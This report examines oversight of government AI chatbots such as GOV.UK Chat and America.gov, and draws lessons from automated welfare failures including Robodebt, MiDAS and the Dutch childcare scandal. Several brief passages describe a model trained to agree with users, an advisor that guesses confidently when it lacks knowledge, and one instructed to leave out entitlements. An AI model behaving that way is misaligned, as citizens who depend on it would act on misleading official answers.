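# Oversight of a Single AI Advisor Serving a Whole Population Through Government

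## How a government AI advisor works and who uses one

A government AI advisor is a chatbot or voice service that a public body offers to everyone in a country, or to a whole group such as farmers, to answer questions about official rules and services. The United States has America.gov, Britain has GOV.UK Chat, and India has Bharat-VISTAAR for agriculture. These services run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training. A developer, usually a private company, trains the model. The operator, here a government agency, deploys it and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt. Citizens type or speak their questions and normally see neither the training nor the instructions.

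Overseeing such a service means checking whether its answers serve the people who ask, and correcting or stopping it when they do not. Oversight changes when the service becomes a *default advisor*, the source of advice people use unless they seek out another. A fault in a default advisor can affect anyone who asks, whereas a confused clerk misleads only the people in one queue. How many people the fault affects depends on where in the system it lies.

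### One question, from the phone to the answer

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) lists some of the questions that the British government expects people to ask GOV.UK Chat. One, from a new parent, is "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a Government Digital Service (GDS) account by the team that built the service, describes how the chatbot handles such a question. GDS runs the GOV.UK website.

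Software screens the question before the model writes an answer. One filter, which GDS calls a pre-generation guardrail, blocks inappropriate questions. Another removes personal details that the parent may have typed. A router then sorts questions by intent into greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK pages can answer. The router is a language model that picks from response strategies GDS wrote in advance. GDS preferred this to a fixed decision path, but it makes oversight harder. An inspector can't read the sorting rules from a flowchart and has to try many questions to see where the router sends each one.

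The parent's question counts as one for GOV.UK content. If the parent had asked whether to go back to work part-time or full-time, the router would probably have classed the question as a request for advice. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), states that the service "does not attempt to provide advice". GDS uses "advice" narrowly, to mean recommending a course of action. Here it means any statement that people rely on when they act, so a parent who reads that a childcare scheme exists and applies for it has taken advice.

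The next step is *retrieval*, in which the software looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Beforehand, GDS uses each page's metadata to favour current and authoritative guidance, leaves out content that contains personal information, and splits the rest into sections by heading. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and the software finds the sections whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for "I've just had a baby" can therefore find a page that never uses those words. The software then reorders the results using weights that GDS set for each type of document, so a current guide can outrank an old announcement. The model receives only the passages that rank above a cutoff. GDS acknowledges that the search still fails on some unusual phrasings.

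The model then receives the question, the retrieved sections and the system prompt, which contains instructions to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance, follow the website's house style and cite the pages used. Each section comes with a description of its page and the headings above it, which help the model match each rule to the right benefit. If GOV.UK has no complete answer, the model is meant to give a partial one and point to the closest guidance.

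A second guardrail checks the draft before the parent sees it. GDS developed both guardrails with content designers, lawyers and red teams. The red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, included staff from Britain's AI Security Institute. GDS says these measures reduce risk but that no application of this kind is foolproof. The answer on the parent's phone includes links to the source pages.

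The service's underlying model has already changed once. GDS built its first prototype in July 2023, and Trendall reports that the service at first used the same technology as OpenAI's ChatGPT before moving to Claude, a model from Anthropic. GDS also replaced most of the software around the model. Citizens still see the same name and house style, but a different company's training now shapes how the model interprets a vague question, which exceptions it mentions and how readily it discloses gaps in its information. Test results from before such a switch are weak evidence of how the service performs afterward, and GDS may switch again because it plans to keep evaluating new models.

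### What every user shares

When two parents in different towns use GOV.UK Chat on the same evening, nearly everything that produces their answers is the same except what they type. The table lists the layers they share, with a hypothetical fault for each. The stored answers layer applies to America.gov, since GDS does not describe stored answers for GOV.UK Chat.

| Layer | Who controls it | A fault that could reach many people |
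|---|---|---|
| Documents | Departments that publish official pages | An old payment rate stays on a page |
| Retrieval and ranking | Operator | The weights push the right page below the cut |
| Router and filters | Operator | A filter blocks questions about domestic abuse as harmful |
| System prompt | Operator | An instruction to be brief leads the model to drop exceptions |
| Model | Developer | Training has left a habit of reassuring people |
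| Stored answers | Operator | One bad answer goes out to everyone who asks the same thing |

Some of these faults affect more people than others. An outdated payment rate misleads only people whose questions draw on the page that lists it. A badly worded system prompt affects every conversation in the country as soon as the operator saves it, including those on subjects its author didn't consider. A tendency in the model affects just as many conversations and is harder to find, because the operator didn't write it and can't look it up.

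A shared layer does not produce identical answers, however. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and differently worded questions retrieve different passages. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, compared results with colleagues and found that America.gov answered a question for some of them and refused the same question for others on the same morning. So a shared fault tends to make bad answers more frequent, which is easy to miss. If a fault spoils one answer in twenty, an official who tries the question three times will see three good answers about 86% of the time.

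Repairs also change the shared layers. GOV.UK Chat covers so many topics that GDS rules out fixes for particular questions and requires every improvement to work across the whole service. This is sound engineering, but people who repair the childcare answer also slightly change the answers on pensions and driving licences, so they need to test those again too.

### When a wrong answer is an alignment failure

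An *alignment failure* occurs when a system pursues or expresses something other than what the people it should serve need. Many wrong answers have other causes. Suppose GOV.UK Chat wrongly tells the new parent that the family earns too much to get help with childcare.

The page may be out of date. If the department raised the income limit in April and nobody edited the page, the model would repeat the old figure. GDS's quality criteria would have trouble catching this error. Two of the criteria are groundedness, which measures whether an answer strictly follows the retrieved content, and factual accuracy, which measures whether its facts match GOV.UK sources. An answer copied from an outdated page can pass both, so someone has to correct the page itself.

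Or the software may have broken. For example, a failed overnight update to the search index could have given the model passages about some other benefit. Engineers can restore the correct answer by restoring the index.

Lacking the relevant information is a different kind of failure. One parent works abroad, for example, and no page on GOV.UK covers the case. GDS's policy is that the service should then give a partial answer that acknowledges the limit, or no answer at all. A parent who learns that the service has no answer can at least look elsewhere. The distinction is less clear if the model guesses confidently. It still lacks the knowledge, but a system that puts a fluent reply ahead of an honest one is also failing to pursue what the parent needs.

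A true alignment failure can happen even when the page is current, the search works and the model is able to apply the rule. The operator, anxious about spending, may have instructed the model to discourage doubtful claims. Or training may have taught the model to agree with people, and this parent began by saying that they surely earned too much. In either case somebody has to change the instructions or the training, because the system is running as built and editing the page or restarting the software will not help.

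These causes look much the same from outside. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts 'America.gov'* (2026) reports that America.gov's answers about politically charged matters began to change during the launch event. The experts Lotz consulted offered several possible explanations, including hidden instructions, stored responses and chance, but could not determine which was correct. Identifying the cause requires access to the prompt, the retrieved passages and the version of the model that produced the answer.

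The definition also raises a dispute over who decides what people need. GOV.UK Chat declines to recommend a course of action, but some people who write to it need a recommendation. GDS would reply, reasonably, that a wrong recommendation from the state does more damage than none. When the chatbot refuses, the parent can see the refusal and ask someone else. When an advisor is instructed to leave out an entitlement, the parent has no sign that anything is missing, which makes this case more serious even if it affects fewer people.

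### Answering, broadcasting and deciding

GOV.UK Chat generates an answer to each question a person asks, and the person chooses whether to act on the answer. A bad answer causes harm only if someone relies on it. Because each exchange is private, a thousand people can receive the same bad guidance without knowing about one another.

Other systems *broadcast*, as when a weather service sends one forecast to every phone in a district. An error reaches everyone on the list at once, including people who would never have asked. But because the message is public, a single expert can spot the error, and the sender can issue a correction to the same list.

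A system that *decides* determines whether a person gets a benefit or how much they owe, and the result takes effect even if the person disbelieves or ignores it. Notice, reasons and a right of appeal protect people subject to these decisions. Chatbots do not usually come with these protections because their operators present them as sources of information.

Real services can move between these types. A chatbot that stores an answer and gives it to everyone who asks the same question over the next two hours is close to a broadcaster for that question, but there is no public text for an outsider to check. A chatbot that fills in application forms is moving towards making decisions. An official or another program may still rule on the claim, but they rule on what the form contains, and a mistake that would once have appeared only in a chat reply is now in a government record. America.gov already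 reuses stored answers in this way, and its operators plan to have it fill in forms.

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) describes a chat box with suggested questions, such as how to update an address with the postal service. People can type, speak or attach a file, and they need no account. The National Design Studio, a White House team under Chief Design Officer Joe Gebbia, built the site. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's shared property and technology, operates it. Its makers advertise that it turns 29,000 websites into one and that every answer comes from official sites, with links to the originals. The site declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice.

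Much less is public about how the chatbot works than about how GOV.UK Chat does. Gebbia has named its models as Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but the site does not display this prominently. It is unclear which model handles a given question. A quirk of one model need not affect everybody, but this protection is partial because both may work from the same instructions and official pages. Lotz reports that the site's own notice allows some answers to be stored for up to two hours. Users can therefore keep receiving a stored mistake after engineers have corrected its source, unless the engineers also clear the stored answers. The suggested questions may expose more people to such a mistake by steering many of them towards the same few wordings. A question to the chatbot about its instructions produced a refusal to share them, and the General Services Administration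 did not immediately respond to a request for information about the chatbot's guardrails.

President Trump signed an executive order on the day of the launch. The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) reports that it directs all agencies to integrate their websites with America.gov, which the administration wants to make the first stop for federal services. Bureaucracy Times' blog post *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) describes the text of the order, number 14432, which makes America.gov "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government." The order applies to services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The Office of Management and Budget has 90 days to issue a memo on how to carry it out, which gives it until late December if the period starts at the signing.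 The order also promises that the portal's AI will be accurate, reliable and transparent, though transparency is hard to reconcile with an undisclosed prompt.

The order requires the site to use Login.gov, the government's shared identity service, for sign-in, but Gebbia stressed at the launch that nobody has to sign in. Bureaucracy Times points out that both can be true because the question box is anonymous and the services behind it will not be. By early 2027, people are supposed to be able to complete forms, applications and renewals on the site, including Medicare enrolment. According to its privacy page, the site saves no conversations, which protects people who ask about debt or illness but leaves overseers little to examine if someone later reports bad advice. But once people sign in to submit a form, there will be a record of what they filed, and the people who run the service will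 have to decide whether that record should include the conversation that led to it.

### Open to everyone, used by some

The people who use a government AI advisor are usually a much smaller group than the population it is open to. Britain has nearly 70 million inhabitants, but GOV.UK Chat is available only in the GOV.UK smartphone app, which had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, and they have to opt in. Between the quiet release on 26 March and the official launch on 14 May, the Government Digital Service (GDS) counted a little over 7,800 people and 15,000 questions. That is about 1.4% of the app's registered users, at roughly two questions each. GDS had not yet advertised the service, so use has probably grown since.

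On those figures, GOV.UK Chat was far from being the default advisor. More than half of British adults say they use AI tools, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom that GDS cites, and three-quarters of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. A new parent in Britain was far more likely to see an AI answer about childcare above search results than in the government's app.

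The government wants the chatbot to handle more questions. Trendall reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them about matters the chatbot could deal with. The early service handled about 300 questions a day, so it would have to grow more than 150-fold to take on 50,000. The number of errors would grow too. If the 90% accuracy that GDS has claimed in tests held in live use, 15,000 questions would produce about 1,500 faulty answers, and one question each from 100 million people would produce ten million.

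The figure of 100 million is an aim Google stated at launch. *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) presents the partnership as a way to help that many people reach federal services faster. America.gov is open to everyone in a country of some 340 million, but the launch coverage gives no count of actual users, and the General Services Administration does not appear to have published one since.

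No government chatbot has yet been shown to serve hundreds of millions of people. Claims about harm on that scale are therefore projections from smaller services, and the early users of those services are a poor sample of later users. People who register for a government app and opt in to a new feature own a smartphone and can manage a login. They can probably also search the website when an answer looks odd. Good results with these users don't show how well the service would work for people who find it hardest to check its answers.

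## When people have no other advisor to turn to

The people who find it hardest to check a chatbot's answers are often those with nobody else to ask. A parent who doubts an answer about childcare can search the web or ring a charity if they have internet access, spare time and some confidence in dealing with officials. Otherwise they have to act on the answer or do nothing.

### Four degrees of dependence

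People depend least on a service that is *one advisor among many*, because they already use several sources and can switch with almost no effort. For example, an office worker in Manchester who has a question about childcare can quickly check a search engine, a commercial chatbot or the GOV.UK website on a smartphone.

A *default advisor* is one that people use out of habit or because officials encourage it, even though they could still turn to others. AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) quotes a greeting on America.gov that gives such encouragement: "Whatever you need from government, start here".

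A service is the *only practical advisor* when other sources exist but require more money, time, travel or skill than the person can manage. A farmer with a basic phone can call a voice service but can't open a website or ask a rival chatbot the same question. The district may have an agricultural officer, but the office could be a day's journey away.

A service can also be the *only advisor with official standing*. A benefit claimant can ask a friend, a charity or a commercial chatbot how much part-time work the rules allow, and may get a correct answer. But only the government's advisor represents the state that will decide the claim, so the claimant has a reason to follow its advice even when every other source disagrees.

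People who use an official advisor may have many alternatives or none. If the office worker in Manchester loses the job and claims a benefit, the search engine and the commercial chatbot are still available, but they matter less. Dependence also varies with the question. The farmer can ask neighbours when to sow, but may have nobody to ask about the terms of a crop insurance scheme. Usage logs don't show how much a user depends on the advisor, because a captive user's question looks the same as anyone else's. An operator would learn more by asking a sample of users what they would have done if the service had been down.

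### Exit, voice and the captive user

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond when a firm or public service gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or complain to try to change it, which he called *voice*. Managers see exit as falling sales, which are hard to ignore but don't show what went wrong. People who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes effort and managers can brush it aside. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps some people from leaving at once and gives their complaints time to work.

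Hirschman's terms give an argument for worrying about a single AI advisor:

1. When people leave a failing service, its operator learns that it is failing.
2. People with only one practical advisor cannot leave it.
3. Complaints and routine checks do not make up for the missing signal.
4. So failures last longer among these people, unless somebody builds a substitute for the signal.

The claim that operators learn from users leaving is weaker for governments than for firms. One of Hirschman's own cases was the Nigerian railways, which went on performing badly while lorries took their freight. The state covered the losses, so managers hardly felt the loss of customers, and the shippers most likely to complain had already gone. Similarly, a government earns nothing from questions to its chatbot and pays for the computing behind each answer, so a fall in use saves it money. Officials may even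 see the fall as good news, assuming that people are finding what they need elsewhere on the site.

Even for commercial advisors, whose users can leave, departures are a poor signal of confident mistakes about eligibility. People leave when they notice a problem, such as slowness or needless refusals, but someone who receives a plausible wrong answer usually doesn't notice. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, an American regulation on wrong advice, gives a hypothetical example. Ms. Hill, aged 22, falls ill and asks about disability insurance. An employee overlooks the special rules for people disabled before the age of 31 and tells her that she doesn't qualify. She applies only a year later, after reading an article about those rules.

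The article gave Ms. Hill something to compare with the official answer. When a population has only one advisor, the greater loss may be that people have no way to discover that they ought to leave. Suppose a fault produces 10,000 wrong answers, and one in ten people who discover the mistake report it. If one misinformed person in a hundred discovers the mistake by consulting a second source, the operator can expect about ten reports. If only one in 5,000 does, the operator will probably receive none. These rates are invented, but whatever the rates, reports fall in proportion to the number of people who can compare answers.

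Many people who use a government's AI advisor can also consult another one. More than a billion people use AI, mostly through commercial products, and a British or American smartphone user can put the same question to a rival in seconds. Commercial chatbots do much less for a farmer with a basic phone. A second chatbot also does not guarantee an independent answer, because America.gov and GOV.UK Chat both run on models that private companies also sell to the public, and rival models may make the same mistakes. For a benefit claimant, a different answer from a commercial chatbot is useful mainly as a reason to press the agency for a ruling.

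Governments can also make it harder for people to stop relying on an AI advisor. If GOV.UK Chat takes over some calls and British officials then close telephone lines to save money, some people who could have called a clerk will have only the chatbot. Its errors will then do more damage, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

This leaves complaints. Political scientists who have built on Hirschman's work disagree about whether people who can't leave complain more, because complaining is all they can do, or less, because a provider that can't lose them has no reason to listen. Either way, people complain only about mistakes they have noticed, and complaints that arrive one at a time can take years to stop a harmful system, as they did with Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

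Press attention can work much faster. AFP reports that America.gov quickly drew notice for contradicting some of President Trump's political claims, and that a day later it stopped answering some political questions. Whatever the cause, the episode suggests that operators can change a national chatbot within a day when journalists and politicians are watching its answers. They are not watching when a farmer gets a bad answer about seed treatment.

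The argument is therefore strongest for people who have only one practical source of advice and ask about things they cannot verify from experience. It is weak for smartphone users who compare answers, so its scope depends heavily on how many smartphone users do this.

### How far people trust an official answer

People with plenty of other sources of advice may still rely on a government AI as if it were their only one if they believe its answers because they come from the government. In January 2024, the Government Digital Service reported that some users in its first trials of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of wrong answers because of the credibility of the GOV.UK name.

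The best-studied official advisor is the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. It is older and simpler than a language model. A taxpayer clicks on a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool displays a conclusion (Cauble 2026). The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, whose work Tax Notes summarises, argue that people may rely on such tools more heavily than on printed guidance because the answer seems tailored to their circumstances. A chatbot that replies to a person's own words should strengthen that impression.

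*Disclaimers*, by the tax scholar Emily Cauble, offers a partial test. It reports on an online survey of 2,404 people in October 2023. Each read about a taxpayer who had followed misleading guidance from the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS publication or the IRS helpline. In some scenarios the guidance had been too generous, and the table shows, for two of these, what share of respondents thought the taxpayer would escape penalties. In others the guidance had been too harsh, and the table shows what share thought the taxpayer would get extra time to amend the return.

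| Source of the guidance | Would escape penalties | Would get extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Tax Assistant | 36% and 49% | 56% and 48% |
| IRS publication | 43% and 48% | 49% and 60% |
| IRS helpline | 43% and 45% | 62% and 49% |

About half the respondents expected the government to protect people from the effects of its guidance. The belief about extra time is legally wrong. The belief about penalties is sometimes right, because a taxpayer who acted in good faith and with reasonable cause can ask the IRS to waive them. The figures show no sign that people gave the automated tool more credit than a booklet or a telephone call, which is some evidence against Blank and Osofsky's suggestion. But the survey measured beliefs about legal protection in hypothetical cases, and people might follow the advice even if they expect no protection.

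There is even less evidence on how often people check an answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source link inside Google's AI summaries on about 1% of visits to pages that showed one. A person whose rent depends on the answer has more reason to check than someone looking up a film. Neither the British nor the American operator appears to have published the share of users who open the links beneath an answer, although both could count this without storing any conversations. Until they publish it, it is unsafe to assume that people use the links as a safeguard.

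### The comparison with no advice

The best argument for a single national service is that many of its users would otherwise get no advice. In India's 2012–13 national survey of farm households, about 59% had received no technical assistance from government or private advisers. A farmer whom no agricultural officer has ever visited may take a warning about the dangers of a single advisor as an argument for having none. The World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Training enough people to close these gaps would take decades and cost far more than a chatbot.

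Cauble makes a related point about tax guidance: people may reach correct conclusions more often with imperfect official guidance than without it. A simple calculation shows when this is enough to justify a service. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is right, *G* the gain from following a right answer and *L* the loss from following a wrong one, both measured against having no advice. The service helps on average if

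*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

If the service's answers are right 90% of the time, it does good on average as long as a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Most questions about opening hours or application forms easily pass this test. Advice to spray a crop may fail it if good advice adds a little to the yield and bad advice destroys the harvest. A household with no savings may also not survive one large loss, even if small gains would outweigh it over many years.

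An average can also hide a group for whom the service is nearly always wrong. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses Blank and Osofsky's research on guidance that misleads people in unusual situations. In one example, the IRS tool leads a taxpayer to conclude that the cost of a home health aide is not deductible, which is arguably incorrect given that person's circumstances. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the agency chose answers that are right for most taxpayers at the expense of those with uncommon cases. For someone in the uncommon group, *q* is close to zero however good the national average is. The harm is limited for those who can afford an accountant, but people whose only practical advisor is the tool may be worse off than with no advice, because they might otherwise have claimed the deduction.

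People who are said to have no advisor usually get advice from somewhere. Farmers ask neighbours and listen to the radio, and many ask the shopkeeper who profits from selling them pesticide. An AI advisor may well be better than the shopkeeper, but to find out, researchers have to compare it with what people did before. They also have to track whether the older sources disappear as people stop using them.

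Despite these objections, there is a good case for launching the service where advisers are scarce, because the alternative is no advice. That does not justify leaving it unsupervised, since the same users could have had a service with better checks. Switching the service off is also more harmful when people have no other source of advice, because they lose their help on the day it stops.

### Who pays when the official answer is wrong

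In the United States, a person who follows wrong official advice usually bears the loss. The US Supreme Court described one such case in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a Navy welder who had retired because of poor eyesight, drew a disability annuity while driving a school bus. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. Congress had tightened the rule in 1982, so that one year of high earnings ended the annuity instead of two in a row. The specialist explained the old rule and gave Richmond an official form with the same information, which the Office of Personnel Management had written in 1981, before the change. Richmond took the overtime and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

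Richmond relied on *estoppel*, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has acted on it. The Court rejected the claim because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises, and the statute denied Richmond the payments. If an official's mistake could create a right to money, officials could spend what Congress had refused. The Court also feared that a flood of claims would lead the government to cut back the free information it gives the public. An administrative board had earlier observed that Richmond would presumably have learned the new rule by asking the Office of Personnel Management, which had published the outdated form.

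The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result nine years before in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), where the claimant met every condition for a benefit except having applied. In June 1974, a Social Security representative met Hansen for about 15 minutes and wrongly told her that she was ineligible for a benefit for mothers. The representative did not recommend a written application, although the agency's handbook instructed staff to do so whenever a person was unsure. Hansen learned the truth in May 1975, applied, and received the maximum 12 months of back payments. The Court refused her payments for the earlier months. The majority reasoned that she could have corrected the error at any time. Justice Marshall, dissenting, replied that applicants who do not know the law inevitably give great weight to what an official tells them. In Hirschman's terms, the majority treated Hansen as someone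 who could easily have gone elsewhere, and Marshall treated her as a captive user.

Congress later provided a remedy for people in Hansen's position. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994) implemented a 1989 law that lets the agency treat misinformed people as if they had applied earlier. The agency can use the date of the wrong advice as the application date, or the date the person met the other requirements if that came later. The regulation's definition of misinformation includes incomplete information, so it can cover an employee who leaves out something the job requires them to mention.

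The regulation's conditions fit a chatbot badly, however. The wrong information must come from one of the agency's employees, in response to a specific request. The agency prefers written evidence, such as its own record of the contact, and will not accept the claimant's word alone. It does not accept general pamphlets or information from other government agencies as satisfactory proof. The regulation does not mention chatbots. America.gov belongs to a different agency and, according to the site, keeps no conversations. On a plain reading, a widow has a remedy if she gets the wrong retirement age from an employee in a Social Security office, but probably not if she gets it from America.gov, even if she kept a screenshot. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) lists benefits, deadlines and eligibility among the subjects the site covers, so such cases are likely to arise.

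Tax law gives little more protection. Cauble describes an example from Blank and Osofsky's book *Automated Agencies*, in which a graduate uses the Interactive Tax Assistant and wrongly concludes that the cost of a business degree is deductible. The graduate still owes the tax and may owe a penalty. The tool's disclaimer consists of a reference to a section of the tax code that few users could interpret. One person in Cauble's survey asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" People who use commercial chatbots for tax questions may fare no better. According to the law firm Wood LLP, the IRS's Taxpayer Advocate Service considers it unlikely that relying on AI advice without consulting a professional would count as reasonable. Officials have not yet explained how that view would apply to a chatbot that the government provides.

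These rules burden people without advisers most. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) distinguishes formal tax law, such as statutes and regulations, from the IRS's informal explanations to the public, such as web pages and virtual assistants. Wealthy taxpayers can pay a lawyer to read the formal law, but others depend on the simplified explanations and bear the loss when these differ from the law.

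A private company can face a different result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that the reply had linked to the correct policy. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the tribunal rejected both arguments and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports that customers did not need to check the chatbot's answer against another page, and that damages were $650.88.

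*Moffatt* does not bind American courts, and a small-claims ruling has little force as precedent even in Canada. The case also concerned an airline's own money, and no legislature had forbidden the payment. But its reasoning about links is relevant to government chatbots, which also link to their sources. If a grieving customer need not check an airline chatbot's answer against the airline's policy page, it seems odd to expect more checking from a benefit claimant who has fewer other sources of advice.

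Liability also affects whether an operator finds out about its mistakes. Air Canada had to pay for a wrong answer, which gave it a reason to look for others. An American agency that is immune from such claims lacks this reason, and if its users also cannot leave, it hears from them only through complaints. The Supreme Court's worry about liability is still serious, because an operator that had to pay for every error might instruct its chatbot to refuse all difficult questions, which would most hurt people with no other source.

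The 1989 law avoids much of this problem. Congress had meant the benefits Hansen wanted for people like her, whereas it had denied Richmond's to anyone with his earnings. Restoring a lost filing date costs the Treasury only what it would have paid if the advice had been right. Congress could extend that remedy to mistaken advice from official chatbots without making the government pay for every wrong answer. Claimants would need proof of what the chatbot told them, such as a dated copy of the conversation that they could choose to keep.

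## What automated welfare systems did when they were wrong

Government chatbots are too new for anyone to have traced the effects of their mistakes over several years. Courts, auditors and public inquiries have published findings of this kind about automated welfare systems. People affected by these systems' mistakes had even less choice than a chatbot's users, because a parent can claim child benefit from only one tax authority.

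### Robodebt and the evenly spread wage

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The tax office recorded each person's yearly earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The department's software therefore divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department compared this average with the income the person had reported for the fortnight and invited the person to explain any difference. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

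Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging those earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each one. To calculate the false debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
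|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, when the true figure is zero. Averaging also understates the July to December earnings, but that error can't offset the false overpayment because the person claimed nothing in those months. The method therefore overstates overpayments for people who earn for part of the year and claim for the rest, which is the pattern unemployment benefit is meant to support.

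Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to Professor Whiteford's analysis of departmental data, described in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Accurate employment dates could also have prevented the debt in the example. The inquiry extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* say that the department often averaged over the employment period given by the employer, which might not match the months worked. They also describe a 10% penalty that the system could add automatically, which would raise the debt in the example to A$6,435.

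The department unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The first warning came before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea. They gave unfavourable advice in November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

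Repaying and compensating people has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government promised refunds in 2020 and paid A$112 million more under a settlement in 2021. A royal commission then uncovered thousands of previously unseen documents, and the claimants reopened the case. In September 2025 the Commonwealth signed a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, including A$475 million for compensation. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 claimants have registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), and most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The last assessed payments should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

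### Fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's system went further than Robodebt, because it accused people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the plaintiffs in *Zynda v. Arwood*, an April 2015 federal lawsuit, the software took the wages an employer had reported for a three-month quarter and spread them across its weeks. If the result didn't match what a claimant had reported, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the system accused tens of thousands of residents between 2013 and 2015. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had followed automatically.

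The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its staff reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* quotes a statement by Democratic legislators that some accused families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in a class action for further damages, and the state then agreed to pay US$20 million. A court approved the payment in January 2024 for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), a small part of the tens of thousands accused. Michigan Public (2022) reports that eligibility depended on when the state had first taken a person's money.

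In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, software selected people for checks, and a harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm. Parents received a benefit towards nursery fees and had to pay a share themselves. If a parent could not prove they had paid their whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the full benefit for the year. A parent who received €12,000 and fell €500 short could owe the entire €12,000. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk-scoring model that helped choose which claims to examine. The model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

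Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and owed them compensation. The National Ombudsman published similar criticism that August. The all-or-nothing rule remained in force until October 2019, when the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, reversed its earlier rulings and allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, and the work was continuing.

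### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most recipients must live in Britain, but HMRC had no good way to find those who had moved abroad without telling it. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used Home Office air travel records to identify claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. The Home Office had advised that the records could not prove where anyone lived. They show an intention to fly, so a passenger who cancels at the last minute appears to have left. Experienced staff therefore first checked tax records for signs that claimants still had a job, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

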